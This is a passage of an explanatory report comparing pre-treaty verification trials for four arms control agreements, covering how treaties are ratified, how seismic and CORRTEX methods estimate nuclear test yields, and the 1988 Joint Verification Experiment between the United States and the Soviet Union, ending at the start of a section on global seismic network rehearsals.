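# Why some verification trials led to ratified treaties and others stalled

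## The four treaties and the trials that preceded them

In an arms control treaty, states agree to limit or give up a weapon or a military activity. Each government wants to know whether the others are complying, and working out how to check has often taken longer than agreeing on the limit. In the 1980s and 1990s, governments held several pre-treaty trials, which test a verification method or procedure before the agreement it would serve is in force. They measured each other's nuclear explosions, practiced running a worldwide network of seismic stations, sent practice inspection teams into chemical plants, and had experts study what an inspector could expect to find at a biological site.

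Two of the agreements, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, were ratified and entered into force. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has a working monitoring system but is still not in force thirty years after governments began to sign it. Negotiations on a protocol to verify the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001. All four had trials, so holding a trial cannot by itself explain the different outcomes.

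### How a treaty becomes binding

Negotiators first adopt a treaty's text, which fixes its form and content, and governments then sign it. For major arms treaties, signature is usually subject to ratification and does not yet bind the state. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, signature shows that a state is willing to continue the process and obliges it in the meantime to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. Ratification is the later, formal act by which the state consents to be bound. The interval gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. The treaty enters into force, and becomes binding on the states that have ratified it, once it has received the ratifications its text requires.

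The treaties set very different conditions for taking effect. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had only two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, and took effect when they exchanged ratifications. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty needs ratification by all 44 states listed in its Annex 2, and takes effect 180 days after the last of them ratifies (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026). Any one of those states can therefore keep the treaty from taking effect, however many others ratify.

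In the United States the president ratifies treaties, but only with the Senate's consent. The Senate itself cannot ratify them, as Rynearson stressed in an interview about its part in treaty-making. Senators vote on a resolution of ratification. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), the resolution passes only if two thirds of the senators present and voting support it, so if all 100 vote, 34 opponents can defeat a treaty. Senators can attach reservations and understandings to the resolution by simple majority. The Committee on Foreign Relations can also decline to act on a treaty. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not lapse at the end of a Congress but stays with the Senate until senators dispose of it or agree to return it to the president. A treaty can therefore remain unratified for decades without any vote against it.

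### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting data, such as satellite photographs, seismic recordings or inspectors' findings. Verification means using that data to judge whether a party is keeping the agreement, though people often use the two words interchangeably.

The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* divides the path from monitoring to verification into steps. The treaty's language defines what counts as compliance. Monitoring systems collect data, and analysts sort and compare it and try to clear up ambiguities. Political leaders then decide whether the findings amount to compliance or violation and, if they suspect a violation, how to respond. The report describes that decision as essentially political because some uncertainty nearly always remains after the analysis, and somebody has to decide whether it is an acceptable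 risk.

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the yield of underground tests, the energy an explosion releases, measured in kilotons of TNT. American seismologists estimated Soviet yields from instruments that were often thousands of kilometres away. Ifft, deputy head of the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, recalls in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that converting seismic signals to yields was so uncertain that the same data could support an estimate above or below the limit. The United States therefore could not establish from its recordings whether the Soviet Union was complying.

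No amount of data removes all doubt, so each government has to decide how much doubt it will accept, which is its adequacy standard. In the preface to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification, SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, treated this as a political question, separate from the technological question of what each technique can detect, and observed that officials argue about it within governments as well as between them. The usual American formula is that a treaty must be "effectively verifiable", meaning that the United States must be confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, quote the arms control adviser Paul Nitze, who told senators in 1988 that a new treaty on intermediate-range missiles gave him "high confidence, not perfect confidence".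 The negotiators of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty recorded an understanding between the two sides that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would be a matter for consultation but would not count as a violation.

### The four agreements

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty prohibits underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Nixon and Brezhnev signed it on 3 July 1974, after only five weeks of negotiation. Its protocol provided for an unusually detailed exchange of data on past explosions and test-site geology, which would have made yield estimates more accurate. But the two sides were to exchange these data only when they exchanged ratifications. Ratification stalled amid charges that the Soviet Union was cheating, so neither side received the data that could have helped to test the charges. From 1976 both governments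 observed the limit anyway, without the verification arrangements that everyone thought essential. In 1988 each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site, in what became known as the Joint Verification Experiment. The treaty entered into force with a new verification protocol on 11 December 1990, together with a companion treaty on nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes the data from the 1988 experiment as key to the treaty's entry into force.

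The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons and requires their owners to destroy them. Because many of the relevant chemicals also have permitted uses, its verification covers the civilian chemical industry as well as military stocks. From the late 1980s, during the negotiations, governments held mock inspections at industrial and military sites. The convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Fifteen years later, *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Daoudi, Hart and colleagues, 2012) described a regime that was verifying the destruction of stocks and inspecting industry. It also reported that fewer than half of the parties had shown that they were carrying out all the key provisions on national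 implementation, such as passing the necessary laws. The regime's largest task, the destruction of declared stocks, was complete by July 2023.

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty goes further than the threshold treaty by banning every nuclear explosion, of any size and in any place. Seismologists from many countries had been running trials of a global monitoring network since 1984, and treaty negotiations ran from 1994 to 1996. The negotiations ended without consensus, so the UN General Assembly adopted the text by vote. The United States was the first country to sign, on 24 September 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* records that the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, two years after President Clinton submitted it.

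In July 2026 the CTBTO (2026), the Vienna body that prepares for the test ban treaty's entry into force, counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. Nine of the 44 states whose ratification is required were missing: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) notes. More than 90 per cent of the 337 planned monitoring facilities are running, on an annual budget of about 130 million dollars, and the network has detected every nuclear test that North Korea has declared. The organisation cannot yet send inspectors to the site of a suspected explosion, because states can request an inspection only once the treaty is in force. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive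 Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* calls this situation "a sort of limbo".

The Biological Weapons Convention differs from the others because the convention itself has been in force since 26 March 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no formal verification regime. A state that suspects another of a breach can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council. Parties also agreed to exchange information on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, but reporting is incomplete. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, counted 48 states that reported for 2016, out of well over 150 parties. A basic difficulty, according to NTI, is that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the potential to make biological weapons.

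The effort that stalled was a later attempt to add verification to the convention. In the 1990s government experts studied verification measures, several governments made trial visits to biological sites, and negotiators worked on a protocol that would have made such checks binding. The talks collapsed in 2001. A working group that the parties set up in 2022 is still looking for ways to strengthen the convention. On 7 December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, reminded the group that the treaty still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

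| Agreement | What it prohibits | Trial | Agreed text | In force | Working verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | Underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Joint measurement of explosions, 1988 | 1974; new verification protocol 1990 | December 1990 | Yes, but hardly used before testing stopped |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Chemical weapons, including existing stocks | Mock inspections, from the late 1980s | Signed 1993 | April 1997 | Yes |
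| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | All nuclear explosions | Rehearsals of a global seismic network, 1984 to 1996 | 1996 | No; nine required ratifications missing | Monitoring yes; on-site inspection not before entry into force |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Biological and toxin weapons | Expert study and trial visits, 1990s | Convention 1972; verification protocol never agreed | Convention March 1975; protocol never | No |

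### Three results a trial can lead to

As the table suggests, a trial can succeed in different ways. It can help negotiators agree on a text, including rules on who may inspect what and how. It can help secure ratification by enough states, or by the particular states required, for the treaty to enter into force. And it can lead to a working system, with trained staff and equipment that collect data and pass them to the parties.

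These results do not come in a fixed order, and one does not guarantee the next. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force sixteen years after the two superpowers agreed on its text. Once its verification system was available, the Soviet side monitored two American explosions before testing ended in 1992. The Americans never monitored a Soviet explosion under the treaty, because Gorbachev had halted Soviet tests in 1991. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, by contrast, has a text and an extensive monitoring system but has not entered into force. Only the Chemical Weapons Convention achieved all three results and then had its verification system heavily used, while the biological protocol achieved none.

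The trials also took place at different stages, which limits what can fairly be expected of each. The 1988 explosions came fourteen years after the treaty was signed, when the limit was long settled but the two governments still had to establish whether they could check it well enough to ratify. The mock chemical inspections and most of the seismic rehearsals took place before there was a text to sign, so they could affect ratification only by shaping that text. The biological convention was already in force, and its trials were meant to inform an addition that negotiators had yet to write. Only two governments had to accept the result of the 1988 measurement, whereas the other three agreements were open to every state.

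### Four candidate explanations

Four explanations of the outcomes suggest themselves, and they do not exclude one another.

One explanation is technical maturity, meaning that a treaty succeeded when the methods for checking it were good enough by the time governments had to decide, and stalled when they were not. A second is political will, meaning that the outcome depended on how much leaders wanted the agreement. Podvig and Woolf reach a similar conclusion about disputes over US-Russian treaties already in force, finding that the parties' commitment to arms control is the primary factor in resolving them. A third is domestic ratification politics, in which a treaty's fate depends on approval rules, such as the Senate's two-thirds requirement, and on whether it has supporters at home. By Ifft's account, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty never had many. The fourth is that the outcome depended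 on whether a trial could settle a measurement dispute that stood in the treaty's way. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017) implies this when it credits the success of the 1988 experiments with leading to ratification.

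## The 1988 joint measurement of nuclear explosions

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty had the clearest measurement dispute of the four agreements. From 1981 to 1990, the American government repeatedly charged that the Soviet Union had probably tested above the 150-kiloton limit, and the Soviet government denied it. The dispute was about how to convert a seismic signal into kilotons.

Seismology had little to do with the choice of limit. According to a Soviet account of the talks, *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974-76* (2007), officials printed the treaty on special paper with the number left blank, and Nixon and Brezhnev settled the figure in Moscow. The Soviet weapons ministries had wanted room for several much larger explosions, including one or two above a megaton. On the American side, according to van der Vink and Paine's *The Politics of Verification* (1993), the head of the arms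 control agency recommended 75 kilotons, Nixon proposed 100, and the Secretary of Defense insisted on 150. Seismic stations outside the testing country could readily detect explosions of any of these sizes and identify them as explosions, but it was less certain whether they could tell 150 kilotons from 200.

### From seismic wave to yield

An underground explosion sends out several kinds of seismic wave. The fastest are P waves, pulses of compression that travel through the Earth much as sound travels through air. Instruments thousands of kilometres away can detect them even from small explosions. In the 1970s American analysts relied on P waves alone, because they had no seismometers on Soviet territory.

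Analysts first measured the largest swing of the ground at each station in the first few seconds of the P wave. They divided it by the duration of one cycle, took the logarithm and added a correction for distance to get the seismic magnitude. According to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, readings from individual stations typically scatter with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units, or 0.10 to 0.15 after corrections for the rock under each station. Analysts therefore averaged the readings from many stations.

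They then converted the average magnitude, M, into a yield, q, in kilotons with the formula

M = A + B log q + bias correction

The constants A and B came from explosions of known yield, American ones in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. To find an unknown yield, the analyst solves for it:

log q = (M − A − bias correction) / B

The United States kept its own values of A and B secret, but seismologists have published similar formulas. *Identifying attacks in the Russia–Ukraine conflict using seismic array data* used one derived for the Soviet test site on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, with A = 4.25 and B = 0.75, and warned that its yields were highly uncertain. They are uncertain because, with a slope of 0.75, doubling the yield raises the magnitude by only 0.23. A magnitude reading that is 0.1 too high therefore raises the estimated yield by more than a third.

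The bias correction accounts for differences in the rock beneath test sites. Nevada lies in a geologically young region where the upper mantle, the layer below the crust, is unusually hot. Hot rock absorbs much of a P wave's energy, so a Nevada explosion looks weaker from far away than it is. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, sits on old, cold, rigid rock that transmits P waves well, so an explosion there produces a larger signal than an equal explosion in Nevada. Applying the Nevada formula to it without a correction would overestimate its yield.

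American officials had seen the effect in 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device, LONGSHOT, on the Alaskan island of Amchitka. The Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons when applied to the distant recordings, because Alaska, like Kazakhstan, lacks the hot mantle beneath Nevada.

The Office's study gathered several kinds of evidence for a similar gap between Nevada and Kazakhstan. P waves crossing the mantle under Nevada lose more of their high frequencies. Heat flow in the western United States is unusually high, and wave speeds there also point to hot rock. The most useful comparison was with surface waves, which travel along the outside of the Earth and largely bypass the hot zone. When seismologists plotted P-wave against surface-wave magnitudes for the two countries' tests, the two sets of points were 0.3 to 0.4 magnitude units apart. A correction of 0.35 made the two kinds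 of magnitude agree.

With the slope of 0.75, an uncorrected bias of 0.35 multiplies every yield estimate by 10^(0.35/0.75), or about 2.9. A 150-kiloton Soviet test would be estimated at roughly 440 kilotons.

### Half a correction

The limit took effect on 31 March 1976. The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which ran the American monitoring network, soon began reporting Soviet yields well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and the Soviet government rejected the claims. Van der Vink and Paine recount that in 1977 a scientific review panel at the centre agreed unanimously that the centre's estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested.

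The panel chose a low correction out of caution, to make it unlikely that analysts would underestimate a Soviet test. But a low correction also makes a legal test near the limit look like a violation. If the true bias is 0.35 and the analyst subtracts half of it, a 150-kiloton test is estimated on average at about 255 kilotons. Later panels urged larger corrections, and the government raised the figure several times over the next decade but kept accusing the Soviet Union of violations. In March 1987 President Reagan reported to Congress that a number of Soviet tests constituted "a likely violation" of the treaty.

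Two observations supported the charge. The largest tests at the Kazakh site had significantly higher P-wave magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, and the Soviet tests had grown larger after the treaty's first two years. The bias accounts for much of the difference in magnitude. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that Soviet testers had followed a similar pattern of growth before the treaty, and that they might have moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from Novaya Zemlya.

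With a correction somewhat below 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests came out above 150 kilotons. The same method put roughly the same number of American tests above that level. All the Soviet estimates were within the scatter expected if no test had exceeded the limit. The study also included a recalculation by the Columbia University seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues of the yields of the six largest Kazakh explosions between 1976 and 1986. Using P waves alone and a correction of 0.35, they estimated yields between 140 and 176 kilotons, averaging 153. The average fell to 150 when they added surface waves where available. In *The Yields of Soviet Strategic Weapons* (1987), Sykes concluded that analysts had generally overestimated Soviet yields and that compliance had held back Soviet warhead development.

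These critics were not independent of one another. Van der Vink directed the congressional study, Sykes sat on its advisory panel, and Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group running its own monitoring project in Kazakhstan. Better support for their view comes from the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons and had little reason to want tighter limits. Its statisticians studied the whole series of Soviet tests, and its verification chief told senators in February 1987 that the pattern fitted compliance with a 150-kiloton limit.

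The government's defence of the charge was also logically weak, because it relied on uncertainty in the measurements, which is no more evidence of a violation than of compliance. When asked in June 1988 to justify the finding, the director of the arms control agency told a House committee that the aim was to verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt. "Right now we don't have that," he said, and he gave this as the reason for calling a violation likely.

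### What a factor-of-2 uncertainty means

Officials described the American method as accurate to a factor of 2, meaning that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Half would fall between about 118 and 190 kilotons. Errors in magnitude follow a bell curve, and because magnitude depends on the logarithm of yield, errors in yield follow a log-normal distribution, in which an estimate is as likely to be double the true yield as half of it.

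The chance that a test above the 150-kiloton limit will pass as legal depends on its yield and the method's uncertainty factor. In natural logarithms, an uncertainty factor F corresponds to a standard deviation of ln F divided by 1.96, which is 0.354 for a factor of 2. A 300-kiloton test lies ln(300/150) = 0.693 above the limit, or 1.96 standard deviations, and will be measured at 150 kilotons or less about 1 time in 40. A 200-kiloton test lies only 0.81 standard deviations above the limit and will pass about 1 time in 5. If the method improves to a factor of 1.3, the standard deviation falls to 0.134, and the 200-kiloton test will pass fewer than 2 times in 100.

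| True yield | Reads 150 kt or less, factor 2.0 | Factor 1.6 | Factor 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 kt | 33% | 26% | 12% |
| 200 kt | 21% | 12% | 1.6% |
| 250 kt | 7% | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
| 300 kt | 2.5% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

In 1987 a Defense Department witness told two Senate committees that a test with an estimated yield of 150 kilotons might, with 95 percent probability, have an actual yield as high as 300. This wording made the extreme end of the range sound nearly certain. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that the chance of a 300-kiloton test reading as 150 or less was below 1 in 40. The chance of two such tests both reading that low was about 1 in 1,600, and for three tests it was about 1 in 64,000. A cheater cannot choose the direction of a random error, so a 200-kiloton test that might read as 150 is equally likely to read as 265.

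In practice, a monitor cannot treat every reading above 150 kilotons as a violation. If a country fires 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons and the measurement uncertainty is a factor of 2, the chance that at least one will read 225 or more is 92 percent. The Office compared this to speed limits, since police do not ticket drivers whose radar reading is only a few miles an hour over. It estimated that a reading would have to reach about 180 or 190 kilotons before a violation became the likely explanation. This leaves a country some room to exceed the limit slightly once or twice.

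A series of tests leaves much less uncertainty than a single test, because random errors shrink when analysts average them. With 20 independent readings, an uncertainty of a factor of 2 for each test becomes a factor of about 1.17 for the average (e raised to the power ln 2/√20). A country that tested repeatedly at 200 kilotons would stand out clearly. But averaging does not reduce an error that every reading shares. If the bias correction is too small by half, the average of 100 tests is as wrong as a single one, though the analyst will be more confident in it. The American charges rested on a shared error of this kind, which more recordings of the same sort could not remove.

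Analysts could reduce the random part by combining different waves from the same explosion. Besides P waves they could use surface waves, and also Lg waves, which the crust guides over long distances. Where the errors of several methods are independent and each has the uncertainty factor K, Z methods together give

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

If each method has an uncertainty factor of 2, combining two independent methods reduces it to 1.6 and combining three reduces it to 1.5. The Pentagon's research agency had tried this on Nevada explosions, and its three measures had factors of 1.45, 1.74 and 2.13 separately and 1.33 together. Most seismologists thought that combining methods would immediately reduce the uncertainty for Soviet tests near 150 kilotons to between 1.5 and 1.6. To reach 1.3, they also had to remove the uncertainty in the bias, which required Soviet explosions of known yield. The government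 never formally adopted the combined method, so its officials kept quoting a factor of 2 to Congress.

Meanwhile the standard for adequate verification had changed. In 1974 the Nixon administration accepted a factor of 2 at 90 percent confidence, which equals about 2.5 on the later 95 percent scale. Nixon's officials, and Ford's after them, reasoned that the United States would detect any sustained testing above the limit, and that an occasional larger test would bring little military advantage. In the 1980s the Reagan administration treated a factor of 1.3 as the standard. Its witnesses argued that most Soviet intercontinental missiles by then had warheads of around 500 kilotons, so a test at 300 to 450 kilotons might have real military value. But 1.3 was also the accuracy the administration claimed for the measuring system it was promoting, and according to the Office many people believed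 the number came from that claim.

### CORRTEX and its weak points

Reagan asked for new negotiations on verification, based on an American technique called CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments). *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, set out the case that the treaties relied on seismology for verification and that distant seismic recordings did not give yields accurately enough.

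To measure an explosion with CORRTEX, a crew drills a satellite hole about ten metres from the hole that holds the nuclear device. They lower an electrical cable into the satellite hole to below the depth of the explosion. As the shock wave expands through the rock, it crushes the cable and short-circuits it at that point. Instruments on the surface send electrical pulses down the cable, and the time each takes to return shows how much cable remains intact. Over a few thousandths of a second, this gives the radius of the shock wave at each moment. A larger explosion drives the wave outwards faster.

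To obtain the yield, analysts fit a formula to this record:

R = 6.29 × W^(1/3) × (t / W^(1/3))^0.475

Here R is the radius in metres, t the time in milliseconds and W the yield in kilotons. For 150 kilotons, the shock wave is about 11 metres out after half a millisecond and 24 metres out after 2.7 milliseconds. The formula is an empirical fit. It works in this short interval because the speed of the wave then varies little between rocks, at least among the mostly silicate rocks in which the United States had tested.

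The method's main advantage is that the signal never passes through the mantle, so differences between the mantle under Nevada and under Kazakhstan cannot distort it in the same way. The monitoring side also does not have to trust the tester's figures. The data exchange in the original protocol included yields for calibration but no way to check them. A government that reported a 150-kiloton calibration shot as 100 would have shifted every later estimate in its own favour. Many experts therefore doubted that the exchange would be useful unless somebody could validate the yields independently.

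The method's main weakness is that small errors in distance become large errors in yield. The formula implies that the radius at a given moment grows only as W^0.175, so doubling the yield pushes the shock wave only 13 percent further. At a radius of 17 metres, an error of one metre is 6 percent, which shifts the yield estimate by about a third. This agrees with the Office's figure of about 50 kilotons for each metre of error at yields near 150 kilotons. Surveyors therefore have to measure the distance between two holes to well under a metre, hundreds of metres underground.

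The formula also assumes a spherical explosion, but testers place the device in a long canister with other equipment. If the device sits at one end, energy rushes to the other, and van der Vink and Paine report that this can change the apparent yield by a factor of three or four. The estimate also depends on which data analysts use. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, 4.5 milliseconds of data gave yields between 45 and 175 kilotons, with an average of 110. When analysts narrowed the window to 3.7 milliseconds, the average fell to 60. They knew which window to choose from experience with similar tests in similar rock. For a small explosion in alluvium, a loose sediment, the standard interval gave only about 60 percent of the true yield.

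The administration predicted that CORRTEX would be accurate to a factor of 1.3 at Soviet sites for explosions above 50 kilotons in the kinds of rock where Americans had tested. The prediction rested on four experiments with satellite holes in Nevada. Officials often left out the condition about the rock when they compared the method with seismology in public. They also called CORRTEX a direct measurement, although, like seismology, it infers yield from the motion of the surrounding ground. It could not detect a secret test, since the monitors need a hole next to a device whose location they know in advance. It also required foreign technicians to spend perhaps ten weeks at a weapons test site, with equipment that could pick up the explosion's electromagnetic pulse, from which a specialist might learn something about the weapon's design.

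The Office concluded in May 1988 that CORRTEX would not be significantly more accurate than well-calibrated seismic methods, since both could measure yields to within a factor of 1.3. It thought CORRTEX could be used to measure a few calibration shots, after which the intrusive method would no longer be necessary. At a hearing the following month, administration witnesses called the study flawed. The committee asked for their technical evidence but received none, and its chairman published an unusual foreword criticising them for making unsupported charges.

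### Private stations near the Soviet site

By then a private group had shown that the Soviet Union would accept foreign instruments. In May 1986, during a Soviet halt to testing, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to set up three temporary seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. The agreement also provided for chemical explosions of known size near the site to help calibrate it. The Office's study reproduces a recording, made 255 kilometres away, of one of these explosions, equal to ten tonnes of TNT (0.01 kiloton). The signal is clear even though waves from a large earthquake near New Zealand arrived at the same time.

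These stations could not settle the dispute over the 150-kiloton limit, because chemical charges of a few tonnes are far smaller than the disputed explosions and the halt in testing meant that there were at first no nuclear tests to record. Their importance was political. In July 1987, members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey continue the work officially by installing 12 stations in the Soviet Union. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviet side gave every sign of being willing, but the White House rejected the plan while continuing to criticise seismologists for having no hard data from Soviet territory. They see this as a strategy to put off a complete test ban. In 1988 a consortium of American universities and the Geological Survey reached their own agreement with the Soviet Academy for a lasting network.

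### Two explosions, in Nevada and Kazakhstan

The two governments eventually agreed that each would try its preferred method on a test at the other's site. Negotiators met in Geneva in November 1987 and planned visits to both test sites for January. Robert Barker, who led the American team, said the joint explosions would follow five or six months later and be used to calibrate monitoring equipment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets to Hold Joint Nuclear Tests*. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' history *Joint Verification Experiment*, senior specialists from the weapons laboratories came to Geneva to help the diplomats. The foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, signed the agreement at the Moscow summit in May 1988.

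The White House had a more specific aim than calibration. In its statement on the day of the first explosion, it called CORRTEX the most accurate technique available and said it hoped the experiment would give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept routine use of the method (Reagan Library, 1988).

Much of the work at the Nevada site involved agreeing on what the visitors could see and touch. An Energy Department index of records from that spring and summer, in the National Archives, lists agreed procedures for weighing the canister, the filling of the satellite hole, the numbered strings of Soviet sensors and the design of "anti-intrusive" devices. These devices were probably meant to stop the instruments from collecting more than the two sides had agreed.

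The Americans fired the first explosion, Kearsarge, on 17 August 1988, with CORRTEX cables in both the satellite hole and the hole that held the device. The Washington Post reported readings of 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The State Department nevertheless said that the test conformed to the treaty, and the chief American negotiator, Paul Robinson, said that its yield was clearly below the threshold. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations, of the kind the Americans had dismissed as unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, which it gave as the planned yield.

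A CORRTEX reading of 163 kilotons with a factor of 1.3 is compatible with anything from about 125 to 212 kilotons, so 140 lies well within the method's promised accuracy. But the readings showed, as critics of the "likely violation" charges had argued, that any method will sometimes measure a legal test close to the limit as above it. American officials trusted their own knowledge of the device over the instrument, but they had not allowed the same margin to Soviet tests that seismic estimates put slightly over 150 kilotons.

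The Soviet test followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Sykes and Ekström (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated its yield from distant recordings, using calibration curves worked out beforehand. They combined surface waves with body waves, which include P waves, and obtained 113 kilotons, very close to the on-site measurements. They put the uncertainty at a factor of 1.28 at 68 percent confidence and 1.62 at 95 percent. The second figure is almost exactly what the formula for combining two factor-of-2 methods gives.

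With only half of a 0.35 bias correction, P waves from a 113-kiloton explosion would have indicated about 190 kilotons. The on-site readings agreed with the curves on which Sykes, Ekström and others had based their view that past Soviet tests were legal, and Sykes and Ekström took the comparison as support for that view. But this was one explosion, and the 95 percent confidence range of their estimate ran from 70 to 183 kilotons. The comparison made a large error in the seismologists' correction look unlikely but did not rule out a small one.

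Soviet data provided further evidence. In June 1988 the two governments finally exchanged the technical data promised in the 1974 protocol, and the Soviet government supplied yields for five past tests. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many more. A seismic array in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of the recent ones, and all four points fell within a factor of 1.3. Four points are few, but the signals were weak and had travelled far, so stations nearer the site could be expected to do better. Outside scientists could have added six more points, for the September explosion and the five earlier tests, but the American government refused to release those yields, although Soviet officials had, by several accounts, agreed to their release. A freedom-of-information lawsuit over the data ended without success when the Soviet Union dissolved.

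### The measurement rules of 1990

The two sides completed a new protocol in 1990 that made the experiment a standing procedure. The protocol is part of the threshold treaty, officially the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), and each verification right it grants depends on the planned size of the test.

| Planned yield | What the other side may do |
|---|---|
| Above 50 kilotons | Measure the shock wave at the site, as CORRTEX does, and record the test at seismic stations that the testing side designates on its own territory |
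| Above 35 kilotons | Inspect the site and take rock samples; above 50 kilotons only if it does not measure the shock wave |
| 50 kilotons or less | Measure the shock wave of a few of the largest tests, if too few bigger ones take place that year |

The last row guaranteed each country practice in measuring the other's tests. If a country held fewer than two tests above 50 kilotons in any of the first five years, the other could still measure two of that country's largest tests that year. From the sixth year, the guarantee fell to one test.

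Preparing for a test took both sides many months. The testing side had to give at least 200 days' notice, stating the date, the location, the rock type and whether the yield would exceed 35 or 50 kilotons. The other side then had 20 days to state which measurements it wanted. If it chose to measure the shock wave, the testing side had to describe the local geology in detail at least 120 days before the explosion, and supply drawings of the outside of the canister.

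Many of the detailed rules addressed a known weakness of the shock-wave method. The satellite hole had to be 11 metres from the main one, plus or minus three metres for a vertical hole. The visitors could survey both holes themselves, because an error of one metre in the distance between them could put the yield estimate off by 50 kilotons. A canister could be no more than 12 metres long and three metres wide, which limited the distortion from an off-centre device. The tester had to fill empty spaces near the explosion, and the visitors could obtain rock samples from up to ten depths. If a test did not fit the standard layout, they could demand a reference test, an ordinary explosion whose measured yield would calibrate their distant seismic recordings of the unusual one.

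The protocol also protected the testing side, which kept sole control of the explosion and did not have to delay it if the visitors' equipment broke down. The testing side's own personnel drilled the satellite hole and could watch the visitors install their instruments. A separate group with members from both sides worked out a schedule for each test.

### What the experiment settled

The trial's firmest result was that the procedures worked. Before 1988 neither superpower's team had placed instruments beside a nuclear device at the other's test site. Both governments now knew that they could fly equipment in, drill and survey the holes, run the cables and still keep the weapon's design secret, and their negotiators could write rules from experience. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, considered getting to know American nuclear physicists more important than any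 monitoring technique. His colleague Evgeny Avrorin made the same point about trust, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Their testimony is relevant to whether the experiment or the wider thaw in relations opened the way to ratification, a question for the comparison of all four cases.

The experiment gave the Americans a Soviet explosion whose yield their own instruments had measured, which the 1974 exchange could not offer. Because the resulting calibration applies to old recordings as well as new ones, it also made the earlier charges easier to judge. But the experiment did not cover the Novaya Zemlya site, where Soviet testing was about to move, and the Office of Technology Assessment had warned that a calibration may hold only for the area around the shot if the rock changes further away.

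The joint measurement neither supported nor refuted the administration's claim that CORRTEX was better than seismology. It covered only two explosions, and analysts would need dozens to tell an uncertainty of 1.3 from one of 1.5. They would also need to know the true yields from a more precise method, such as chemical analysis of the radioactive debris, which is accurate to about 10 percent. In Nevada the Soviet seismic estimate came closer to the reported planned yield than CORRTEX did, and in Kazakhstan the two methods nearly agreed. The negotiators did not need to decide which method was better, because the protocol allowed both for the same tests. The United States obtained the routine on-site measurement it had asked for, along with seismic stations on Soviet territory.

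The American government did not formally withdraw its accusation before the Senate approved the treaty in September 1990. But the first Bush administration's report on Soviet compliance, issued that February, dropped the phrase "likely violation" and said only that "past evidence suggested" that a number of Soviet tests had exceeded the limit.

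## Rehearsals of a global seismic network, 1984 to 1996

The 1988 experiment dealt with announced explosions at known test sites, and the two governments disagreed only about how large such explosions were. Monitoring a ban on all nuclear explosions is harder. Monitors have to detect a single explosion anywhere in the world, possibly small and deliberately hidden, and distinguish it from the earthquakes and mining blasts that occur every day. That takes seismic stations on every continent, common rules for reporting their data, and a centre to combine the reports. A group of seismologists meeting in Geneva spent twenty years designing such a system and ran three large tests of it.

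### The Group of Scientific Experts

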